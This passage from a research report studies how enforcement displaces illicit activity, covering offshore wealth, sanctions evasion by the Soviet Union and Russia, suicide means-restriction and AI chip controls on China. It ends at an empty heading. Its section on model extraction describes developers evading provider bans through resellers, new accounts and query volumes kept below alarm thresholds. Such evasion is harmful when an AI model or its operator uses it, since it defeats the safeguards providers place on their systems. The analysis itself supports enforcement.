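The Common Reporting Standard covers financial assets but not property. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025), in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, used official records of British property purchases by foreign companies to show that offshore investors replaced some of their financial assets with property when automatic exchange began. Parrinello puts the amount at about $45 billion, or 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016. That is a diversion ratio of 0.09 for property in one country.

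Offshore companies were already buying more British property before the standard existed. Johannesen, Miethe and Weishaar (2022) found in *Homes incorporated* that these companies' share of the market in England and Wales grew rapidly between 2005 and 2015. The growth in purchases therefore cannot by itself measure displacement.

The total for all countries is even less certain. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite research suggesting that owners may have converted about a quarter of their offshore financial wealth into property. Total offshore financial wealth remained steady, so if they did, new money or rising share prices must have replaced what left.

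After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain tried to close this gap by requiring offshore companies that owned British property to name their real owners in a public register. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad*, found that purchases by companies from havens then fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies. The fall remained when they excluded the havens that Russians favoured, which suggests that sanctions were not the main cause. They found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies.

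Many owners have still not complied. In January 2026, Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain* reported that offshore companies owned nearly 100,000 properties in England and Wales, worth about £460 billion, and that the real owner remained hidden in 44% of cases.

Governments also plan to exchange information on property and on crypto-assets such as Bitcoin, which the standard left out too. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to sharing data on crypto-assets, but only 50 on property. Parrinello expects the first exchanges in 2028, more than a decade after the first investors moved their money into British property.

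## Export controls on the Soviet Union and Russia

Unlike tax evaders, who each decide where to move their money, a government that wants restricted technology can list what it needs, set a budget and assign each item to the agency most likely to get it. The Soviet Union did this during the Cold War. Russia has also searched widely for foreign parts since invading Ukraine in February 2022, and has paid high prices for some of them, but its supply of the goods most useful for making weapons appears to have shrunk.

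### The Soviet shopping list

Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which they set up in 1949. By 1985 its members were the United States, Canada, Japan and 12 European countries, including Turkey. They agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Each member enforced the lists through its own export licences.

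The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes for obtaining Western technology. In the first, weapons designers in 12 industries told the Military Industrial Commission, a group of senior defence-industry managers, which foreign documents and equipment they wanted. The commission turned their requests into lists and divided them among the KGB, military intelligence, trade and science agencies, and the East European intelligence services. It set aside about half a billion rubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year for this.

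The Soviet Union planned to switch between legal and covert acquisition. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a state committee spent scarce foreign currency on legal purchases and asked the intelligence services to get whatever it could not obtain openly. Much of the material required no spying, since about 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that the Soviets collected each year were unclassified. But the intelligence services supplied about 90% of the information that the Soviets considered most significant.

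Western governments knew these details largely because of Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he gave the French thousands of pages on the KGB's technology collection, and France shared them with the United States. The Office of the Secretary of Defense did not name its source and wrote only that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly. Internal Soviet records are better evidence than outsiders' guesses, but Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings they reported, and the American officials who published the figures wanted stricter controls.

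In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors fully or partly met about a third of them. The American officials took this as a strong sign that Western security and export controls were having an effect. That is plausible, but unmet requests stayed on the list for the following year, so some of the other two-thirds were only delayed. The success rate also counts every request equally, although a planner will put the most effort into the most important items.

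### Silicon, computers and propellers

The second programme bought production equipment and materials in bulk, often through illegal trade. The clearest case of displacement involved the high-purity silicon used to make chips. This silicon was not under export controls before 1980, and the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of it, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After Western governments restricted the sales, the Soviets continued to get silicon through middlemen. The Office of the Secretary of Defense did not report how much arrived afterwards, so nobody can calculate a diversion ratio from its account.

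Many of the middlemen were private traders working for a fee or commission. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries, including Austria and Switzerland, which were outside CoCom. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 his front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven advanced American computers for the Soviets, but Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment in transit. Officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries involved in such diversions, and suspected there were many more.

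Companies in CoCom member countries also broke the rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, supplied the controllers. The exporters described the equipment as a simpler type that the rules allowed. After the sale became public in 1987, American politicians blamed it for making Soviet submarines quieter and therefore harder to track. The machines' contribution is uncertain because the Soviets were also trying to quiet their submarines in other ways. By 1985 their military intelligence service had acquired a Western acoustic analyser for this purpose.

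### Did copying hold back Soviet computers?

Acquired technology can help a country finish a weapon sooner or build a better one. According to American figures reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), Western technology eliminated or significantly shortened research stages in 27% of the roughly 5,000 Soviet projects it helped each year, and raised the technical level in 66%. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years in developing new radars. Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that the basic time needed to bring advanced Soviet weapons into service had stayed about the same. The Soviets had apparently used the help mostly to build more sophisticated weapons.

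Computing is the field where critics most often argue that copying did harm. Ryad, the Soviet bloc's family of large computers, copied the architecture of IBM machines. Critics say that Soviet engineers could therefore start work only after IBM released a product, and that they got too little practice designing their own computers. IBM introduced its 370 series in 1970, and the Soviet commission was still asking for documents on it in the mid-1970s.

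The American findings partly support this argument. The main Soviet weakness was in engineering advanced devices for mass production, rather than in basic research. Working from finished foreign designs gave Soviet engineers little practice at this. Copying chips was also becoming harder. The Soviets had copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept part of its name, but newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections to trace. A copier would also have to master the manufacturing steps, which aren't visible in the finished chip. The American officials therefore expected the gap to widen.

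Until then, however, the gap had been narrowing. The same officials estimated that the West led in microelectronics by 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and by four to six years in 1985. They attributed most of the Soviet gain to Western production equipment, of which the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces, so the gain doesn't prove that copying designs worked. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that depending on the West made the Soviets fall further behind.

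The 1985 note *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* argues that a country saves a great deal of time and money by copying each new version of a machine exactly. A country that does this needs a steady supply of new versions, which exporting countries can withhold.

The Soviet Union also turned to copying because it was already behind. The Office of the Secretary of Defense blamed the lag on poor incentives, inflexible bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West, all of which would have slowed a purely domestic computer industry too. Soviet engineers had designed a successful large computer, the BESM-6, in the 1960s, but that doesn't show that Soviet factories could have produced its successors in quantity. Copying probably left the Soviets closer to the leaders than they would otherwise have been, but unlikely to overtake them. A developer that trains its model on a rival's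 outputs may face the same trade-off.

### Exports rerouted to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and other countries banned a wide range of exports to Russia. European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan then rose sharply. These three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between them and Russia with few checks.

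Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, measured this trade with monthly records from 2017 to 2023. They simultaneously compared exports to these countries with exports to the rest of the world, months before the sanctions with months after, and sanctioned goods with other goods. This removes the effect of anything that raised all exports to Kazakhstan, or all exports of laptops. EU and British exports of the main types of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about 25–45% more than exports of other goods. New routes appeared within two to four months.

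About half of the additional exports never reached the country listed on their paperwork. The usual route from Europe to Central Asia crosses Russia, and the goods apparently stayed there. For one type of vehicle part, the imports that Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded had normally about matched the exports that Europe recorded sending them. In 2022 they recorded only 30% of the number Europe recorded sending.

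The 2025 version of *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov) estimates that the rerouted trade offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact, a diversion ratio below 0.1. The ratio was much higher for some products. Direct exports of large-engined cars to Russia fell by $606 million while exports to the three countries rose by $274 million, a ratio of 0.45. The ratio exceeded 0.5 for more than 450 product categories, and for portable computers it was well above 1.

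A Brookings analysis described the export boom in the region as far too large to serve local customers. Both findings can be right, because the extra trade was equivalent to 8–11% of GDP in the small economies of Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, but Russia's direct trade with Europe had been much larger.

The 10% figure also leaves out other intermediaries, such as Turkey and Hong Kong, and goods that Russia bought from new producers. Chupilkin and colleagues found that China and Turkey did more to fill the gap than rerouting did. Using data to 2024, Ito (2026) similarly found in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* that direct European shipments of embargoed goods fell sharply, while China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian Sea increased their sales of comparable goods to Russia.

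Europe had some success in closing the route through Central Asia. In February 2023 it restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and the amount going missing then fell relative to other goods. Rerouting was also weaker for products that buyers usually pay for with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller, probably because the banks at both ends must check who the customer is.

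### Battlefield goods

The sanctioning countries keep a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs most for its weapons, from chips to bearings and machine tools. The Kyiv School of Economics publishes a quarterly series on Russia's imports of these goods. In the first edition, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that the value of these imports dropped to well under half its earlier average just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Imports from China began to recover by late 2022, but total imports have not returned to their pre-war level, even though Russia's war industry needs more of these goods than before.

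China's share of the total rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75–85%, but China didn't necessarily send more of everything. The second edition, by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), gives the example of parts for radar, transmission and display equipment. China's share of these parts rose from 39% to 81% because other suppliers had left the market, even though the value of China's deliveries fell by more than half.

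Russia had the most trouble replacing chips. Before the war it bought them mainly from the Netherlands, spending about $20 million a month in 2021 but $63 million that December. The extra purchases equaled about two months' normal supply, which suggests that Russia was stockpiling. After the controls, Hong Kong became the largest source, but its monthly sales barely replaced even the Dutch ones. Some of the Hong Kong chips are probably Western products that a reseller has marked up. Most other trade of this kind involves less disguise than the dummy servers that, as Risinger and colleagues note, smugglers have used to hide American AI chips bound for China. A war requires such large quantities that Russia depends on ordinary distributors in countries that don't apply the controls.

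Pressure on countries that supply Russia can work quickly. Russia's monthly imports of certain electronic parts from India rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that they risked sanctions for handling payments for sensitive goods, and by September monthly imports had fallen to $7 million. Funke and Wende (2025), in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, also found that secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for trading with a sanctioned country, are effective at restricting critical technology, although their result comes from an economic model. It is unknown whether Russia replaced the Indian parts with parts from elsewhere.

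*Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024) reached a much less encouraging conclusion about total imports, finding that Russia's imports of battlefield goods had recovered almost to their pre-war level. A FREE Policy Briefs summary of the same title puts them at $12.5 billion in 2023, 2% below that level.

The disagreement may come partly from the data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and fairly complete customs records were available through unofficial channels only until 2023. The 2026 editions use figures reported by Russia's trading partners. Some partners have reason to hide this trade, and the United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion, so the value of imports probably fell less than they report. But even if imports recovered to within 2% of their old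 value, Russia may have received far fewer goods than before.

### Value is not quantity

Public debate about sanctions often uses the value of imports to measure four different things: the number of units the buyer gets, their price, their quality and their delivery time. Suppose a factory buys 1,000 chips a month at $100 each. Controls cut off its supplier, and the factory takes three months to find another, which charges $200 each. The factory keeps the same budget, and one in ten of the new chips doesn't work.

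| Each month | Before | Months 1–3 | From month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import value | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Price per chip | $100 | – | $200 |
| Chips delivered | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Working chips | 1,000 | 0 | 450 |

From the fourth month, the factory gets 55% fewer working chips each month than before the controls, though anyone who looked only at import value would conclude that the controls had failed. Over the first year it gets 4,050 working chips instead of 12,000, a fall of about two-thirds.

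Something similar happened with Chinese ball bearings. Bank of Finland figures reported by Fortune (2025) show that the value of China's bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price about doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02). Bearings belong to a group of battlefield goods whose total import value has probably fallen little, because Russia also found suppliers in Malaysia, Thailand and Kazakhstan. If those suppliers raised their prices as much as the Chinese did, Russia got far fewer bearings for the same money.

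The same calculation applies to the $12.5 billion of imports in 2023. If prices had risen by 40%, a 2% fall in value would mean 30% fewer units. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French economics institute CEPII, estimates a much larger price increase for strategic products, 122%, which would mean 56% fewer units. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two studies may not cover the same goods. BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) reports that Chinese exports to Russia grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, but that total covers all goods, including unrestricted ones.

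### What a price premium proves

A higher price is evidence that controls are working only if the quantity bought has fallen. If controls make a product scarce, its price rises and the buyer gets less of it. If a war makes the buyer want more, the price also rises, but the buyer gets more.

Several studies have found that Russia pays more for sanctioned goods, but their estimates vary widely. The Moscow Times (2025) reported a Bank of Finland finding that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for other countries. The bank's *From sanctions to price surges* found that prices also rose for sanctioned goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Chupilkin and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, found that the price of Chinese dual-use and industrial goods rose only 10–15% more than that of unsanctioned goods. Prices of goods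 that Russia bought through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by about 70%.

The largest reported premium is from Risinger and Hilgenstock, who find that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for battlefield goods (a 300% premium). Yet across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war. The two figures use different benchmarks. Suppose China sells a part to other customers for $25, the average world price is $80, and Russia pays China $100. Russia's premium is 300% by the first measure and 25% by the second.

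Part of the 300% may reflect better products. These prices are averages for a category of goods, so they rise when a buyer moves to more expensive models, as Russia might do when replacing German equipment with the best Chinese equivalent. Russia was already paying China more than other buyers did in 2021, before the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how a researcher handles extreme prices and incomplete quantity records. In their data, the premium across all suppliers also appears to have declined recently.

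Machine tools show why price and quantity should be considered together. They are the only group of battlefield goods whose imports have grown since the controls began. Russia also pays a premium of nearly 300% on machine tools from China, which is now almost the only seller. If the growth is in value, higher prices could explain some or all of it. If Russia is getting more machines, the controls have made its factories more expensive to equip but have not stopped it from equipping them.

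CEPII attributes the rise in Russian import prices mainly to exporters taking larger profits. Transport and insurance added only about 3%, and roundabout routes didn't explain the overall increase. The premium Russia pays therefore goes largely to its suppliers, which gives them a reason to keep selling, as higher prices do in the drug trade.

Quality is harder to observe. In 2023, about 40% of Russia's battlefield imports were goods produced for companies based in the sanctioning countries. A Western chip works equally well whether it arrives through Hong Kong or from the Netherlands, so for that share of imports the controls may have raised the price without lowering the quality. Chinese substitutes may be worse, or they may be good enough for the purpose, but trade statistics don't show which.

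Trade statistics also don't show which Russian buyers had to go without. Most of these goods have civilian uses, and a government at war can supply chips to missile factories before car factories. Halving total imports could therefore reduce weapons production by much less than half. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find controlled Western components in Russian weapons. This proves that some get through, but it doesn't show how many more weapons Russia would have built without the controls.

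## What made displacement large or small

Much of the difference in measured displacement came from how good the alternatives were and how hard they were to reach. Rerouting European goods to Russia through its neighbours offset less than a tenth of the loss, while displacement offset about four-fifths of the loss for offshore deposits. After the OxyContin reformulation, heroin deaths replaced opioid deaths one for one.

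### Which alternatives people accept

*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) offers a way to predict which alternatives offenders will take. It draws on rational choice theory, which assumes that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward. Each type of offence has "choice-structuring properties", the opportunities, drawbacks and benefits that attract some people and put off others. These might include the skill it takes, the money it brings in and the risk of meeting the victim. Two offences are close substitutes if they share the properties that matter to the offender. A burglar who avoids confrontation is unlikely to take up mugging, even though both crimes bring in money.

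Offences that look alike to an outsider may be poor substitutes. After police closed a street market for marijuana in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed that the trade had moved to another drug market. But according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, that market sold heroin, and none of the marijuana dealers turned up there.

Whether an AI developer can substitute one rival's model for another depends partly on price, how many answers the developer can collect before triggering an alarm, and how well each model performs the skill the developer wants to copy. Two closed models with similar overall scores are poor substitutes for a developer who wants to copy coding skill if only one of them is good at coding.

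### Household gas in Britain

The best-known evidence on switching concerns suicide. British homes once used coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. The carbon monoxide content fell during the 1960s, and *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by gas fell with it among men and women of all ages.

*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing an opportunity can prevent suicide, it should also prevent crime, which usually has a weaker motive.

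Their figures imply a diversion ratio of only about 0.12, because gas suicides fell by roughly 2,300 and other suicides rose by roughly 270. A longer period gives a much higher ratio. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* reports that between 1958 and 1977 gas suicides fell from 2,637 to 8 and all others rose from 2,661 to 3,936, a ratio of 0.48. But more than half of that rise came before 1963, when gas suicides had not yet fallen much, so switching probably explains little of that part. Unemployment may explain some of the rise. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other methods from 1955 to 1980, though two series that both rise over 25 years can correlate without any connection.

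Results in other countries were less encouraging. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that after the gas became safer, the overall suicide rate fell by only 10% in Scotland and rose by 31% in the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argued that suicide was already becoming more common in both countries, which hid the benefit, but they acknowledged that their evidence did not refute displacement. The Dutch figures partly support them. Gas suicides fell by 14 per million people while suicides by other methods rose by 34, so even if another method replaced gas in every case, most of that rise must have had another cause. Lester's analysis found displacement in the Netherlands but not in Scotland.

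Some groups switched more than others. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that a rise in overdose deaths partly offset the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men in England and Wales. Older men hardly switched, although doctors prescribed the most dangerous drugs to them more often than to younger men. This fits Cornish and Clarke's theory that an alternative has to be acceptable as well as available.

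However, the argument from suicide to crime has a weakness, because a suicidal crisis can be intense but short. Lim and colleagues note that many attempts are impulsive, so an obstacle that only delays a person can save a life. A company's wish to catch up with a rival may be less intense, but it lasts for years, so a delay may not be enough to stop it.

### The cases compared

In the table below, only the last column reports measurements. Most of the entries for cost, demand and quality are judgements.

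| Case | Coverage | Cost of switching | Cost of entry for a new supplier | Strength of demand | Quality and harm of the substitute | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey City hot spots | Two small areas | High | High, rivals hold other corners | Strong | Similar | Visible crime also fell nearby |
| Bogotá patrols | 756 street segments | Low for thieves | Low | Strong for theft, brief for violence | Similar | No citywide fall above 2–3% |
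| Coca spraying, Colombia | Sprayed land only | Moderate | Low | Strong | Same crop | Less coca where planes sprayed, long-distance displacement unknown |
| Trafficking crackdowns, Mexico | Some municipalities | Low | High, rivals fight for territory | Strong | Same drugs, more violence | Violence rose on alternative routes |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Much of the supply | High at first | High, needs a large plant | Strong | Weaker drug | Hospital admissions halved, then nearly recovered in 18 months |
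| Cold-medicine laws, 2004–06 | Mainly small American producers | Low | Low for existing Mexican producers | Strong | Same drug | 36% fewer laboratories, no measured fall in use |
| OxyContin, 2010 | One brand of pill | Low | Low | Very strong | Deadlier | No fall in combined deaths |
| Piracy blocks, Britain | One site, then 19, then 53 | Low, then higher | Low | Moderate | Similar films, unfamiliar sites | Paid viewing rose only after the larger blocks |
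| Darknet market closures | Usually one market | Low | Low, though trust takes time | Strong | Similar | Trade soon recovered |
| DDoS-for-hire takedowns | One service to about half | Low | Low | Weak for many customers | Similar | Falls of up to 40%, for 13 weeks at most |
| Bank treaties, from 2009 | About a tenth of a full network | Low | Low | Strong | Equally secret | About four-fifths of lost deposits moved to other havens |
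| Automatic bank reporting | Most havens, but not property | Moderate | High | Strong | Property is harder to sell | Untaxed share fell from over 90% to about 27% |
| Controls on the Soviet Union | 15 member countries by 1985 | Moderate | Low for front companies | Very strong | Often the same goods, later | Collectors met about a third of requests |
| Battlefield goods for Russia | Western suppliers, not China | High | High for chipmakers, low for resellers | Very strong | Dearer, sometimes worse | Estimates range from a large lasting fall in value to near recovery |
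| Household gas, England and Wales | Every home on the supply | High for many people | Not applicable | Intense, often brief | Less acceptable to some | Suicides fell by about a third |

Hindsight affects these judgements, because switching looks easy once people have switched. Comparisons within a single case are more convincing, since the buyers and the product stay much the same while the coverage of enforcement changes. Tax evaders moved their money from havens that had signed a treaty to havens that had not. British viewers turned to paid services after courts blocked 19 piracy sites, but not after courts blocked only one.

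A measure that hits more suppliers does not necessarily cover more of the market. The 2022 takedown of DDoS-for-hire services hit more domains than the 2018 takedown but missed the two largest services. Coverage also differed between measures in suicide prevention. The change to household gas reached every home on the supply, while later rules on car exhaust applied only to new cars. Lim and colleagues found that the results of the exhaust rules varied widely between countries.

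Low coverage matters less when switching is hard. The dealers in Jersey City had a strong motive to keep selling but no easy alternative, whereas OxyContin users could switch to heroin.

The difficulty of entering a market seems to affect how long a shortage lasts more than how severe it is at first. Methamphetamine use and DDoS attacks both fell sharply, but attacks recovered far sooner, because an operator can put a website back online much faster than a chemical company can build a plant.

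### Five expectations for model extraction

These patterns suggest five expectations, each of which evidence could contradict.

1. A ban by one provider will move most of the banned developer's demand to other providers, or to resellers of the same model. Competing models can answer many of the same prompts, so the developer needs to change little of its software. If the banned model is far ahead in a skill that the developer wants, the developer will try harder to get back in under other names. The expectation fails if queries fall at one provider without rising anywhere else.

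2. Restrictions on many channels at once will lower total transfer more than the same restrictions imposed one after another. If providers act in turn, a developer can collect what it needs from those that have not yet acted, and it keeps the answers when they do. American methamphetamine producers had the same advantage when Congress restricted one form of their ingredients at a time. The best channel left open limits what even a joint effort can achieve, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that developers have already downloaded. If providers tighten together and developers still obtain as much as before, the uncovered channels are good enough to replace the closed ones.

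3. Well-funded buyers will pay more before they stop. Suppose enforcement raises the cost of a set of answers from $2 million to $6 million. A developer that expects to earn $50 million from the improvement keeps buying, while one that expects to earn $5 million gives up. Enforcement would then remove the small buyers first and might hardly affect the total. Higher prices alone would not confirm this. Researchers would need to see large developers buying almost as much as before while smaller ones drop out.

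4. The effects will appear first as delay and lower quality. A developer needs time to find new accounts, and a new supplier may be slower or less reliable, as methamphetamine remained weak for months after its price had recovered. The delay may not be visible at once, because a developer with a store of saved answers can keep training. It should become visible when a provider releases a much better model and the developer needs new answers. Comparing how long developers take to match successive closed models would test this, if the comparison allowed for changes in their own research and computing power.

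5. New resellers will appear quickly where entry is cheap. A reseller needs accounts, a way to take payments and some software, whereas a company that wants to offer its own leading model has to train one. Closing resellers should therefore have a short effect unless providers also make accounts harder to obtain. Identity checks might do this. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no evidence that offenders had turned to other crimes. If closed resellers stayed closed and nobody replaced them for months, entry would be more expensive than it looks.

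### Limits of the analogies

A lapse in enforcement matters more for AI models than for drugs, because a developer can reuse a model's answers. Six weeks without enforcement makes drugs easier to get for those six weeks, but the same lapse could give a developer enough answers to train several models, including some it has not yet planned. The timing of a takedown also matters more, since a six-week interruption achieves little once the developer has collected the answers.

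Most of the earlier cases involved thousands or millions of people, some of whom gave up when the activity became less convenient. Only a few companies are trying to build leading AI models, and one persistent company can keep total transfer high, especially if it publishes an open-weight model that the others can use. Companies can also assign staff to find a way around a ban, which makes the Soviet Union a closer comparison than a street dealer. However, a company has assets, a reputation and often foreign customers, so the threat of sanctions may deter it more than the threat of arrest deters an addict. With so few companies, researchers can't rely on averages, because a single change of strategy or an unusually good research team could look like an effect of enforcement.

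Published studies favour cases with good data, such as bank deposits, website visits and hospital admissions, so they may understate displacement into channels that nobody records. Economists also look for sudden, large interventions because their effects are easier to detect, so the literature may overstate what routine enforcement achieves. In the crime-prevention studies that the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing tabulates, researchers looked for movement to another place far more often than for a change of method, although a developer that loses its accounts is more likely to change how it gets answers than to relocate.

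## AI chips: smuggling, overseas rental and the November 2026 rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have made up part of the loss by buying weaker chips that Nvidia designed for them, using smuggled chips and, increasingly, renting computing power in South-East Asia. In November 2026 the American government restricted renting too, so the controls now cover most of the channels developers had used to get around them.

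### From banned chips to rented ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most leading developers use, then sold China weaker versions that stayed within the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which the US government restricted in April 2025.

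Chinese companies' demand for overseas computing power grew steadily from that month, according to Financial Times sources cited in CNews' *Санкции США нипочем* (2025). Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres, rented from owners outside China to stay within the law. The timing fits displacement from the H20, but demand might have grown anyway, since both companies also used the rented centres to serve foreign customers.

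Renting was lawful because export controls applied to goods. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a company providing computing power ships nothing to the user, so the regulations did not apply to the service. BIS now maintains that suppliers already needed a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

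Meanwhile, smugglers were sending banned chips through third countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, although the two countries may also record goods in transit differently. The missing European exports to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan left a similar gap in trade records.

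### How much computing power China gets

Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would provide the same computing power. The table lists the main estimates.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | To end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Legal imports and domestic chips | About 1.2 million | To end of 2025 | Implied by another estimate |
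| Rented abroad | 1 to 1.2 million | Late 2026 | Possibly 670,000 to 9 million |
| All channels, first estimate | 2.8 million | April 2026 | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| All channels, later estimate | 4.6 million | October 2026 | Not stated |

The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and Epoch AI is 90% confident in the range. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the bottom of the range would be right only if almost no smuggling had escaped notice. Epoch AI estimates that these documented cases equal about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, which implies the table's figure of 1.2 million for legal and domestic supply.

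Other smuggling figures use different units. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and an assumption of 276,000 in 2026. The second figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which assumed that smugglers would take 4% of planned American production. A Hudson Institute article gives the think tank's estimate of that production as 6.89 million B300-equivalents, 4% of which is 276,000. The 2026 figure therefore almost certainly counts B300s, which are much more powerful than the chips of 2024. If the assumed 4% is accurate, smuggled computing power would have grown by far more than the doubling that the two numbers suggest.

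Black-market prices doubled in the months before July 2026, according to the Financial Times report that Expansión cites. As with Russia's imports, a higher price doesn't prove that buyers are getting less. The price of legally renting a B300 also rose by 70% in the year to October 2026, so growing demand for AI chips everywhere could explain much of the increase.

Estimates of rented capacity are even less certain because cloud companies don't publish what their Chinese customers use. A May 2026 analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started from the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud providers own and allowed for what American AI laboratories rent. It could only narrow the Chinese share to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

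According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress estimated rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million, and expected it to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. It made this forecast before the November rule. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is in South-East Asia, according to the institute's figures in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

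*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, also estimates that China rents about a fifth of its computing power. For computing power that can train the most advanced models, the estimate is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that China rented more than a third of the total. The estimate fell because of a new estimation model, so the drop doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

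ChinaTalk's April total of about 2.8 million, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, came from adding up chips. A colleague reached about the same figure by estimating how much computing power China's AI industry needed, but called that method less precise and warned that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. The November figures imply a total of around 6 million, well above the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million. When estimates from different months differ, the cause could easily be a change in method rather than in supply.

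Domestic production is small by comparison. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. The main obstacle to producing more is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If the institute's assumption about smuggling is right, China will get more computing power from smugglers than from Huawei.

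TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, nevertheless expects domestic suppliers to capture nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. That share could be high even if domestic supply is small, because few American chips now enter the market legally. Since January the United States has considered applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, but in August TrendForce still regarded shipments as highly uncertain. China had also restricted H200 imports and encouraged companies to use domestic chips.

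Leading Chinese models still depend on American hardware. Expansión reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. A more recent analysis cited by ChinaTalk suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

### How the November 2026 rule works

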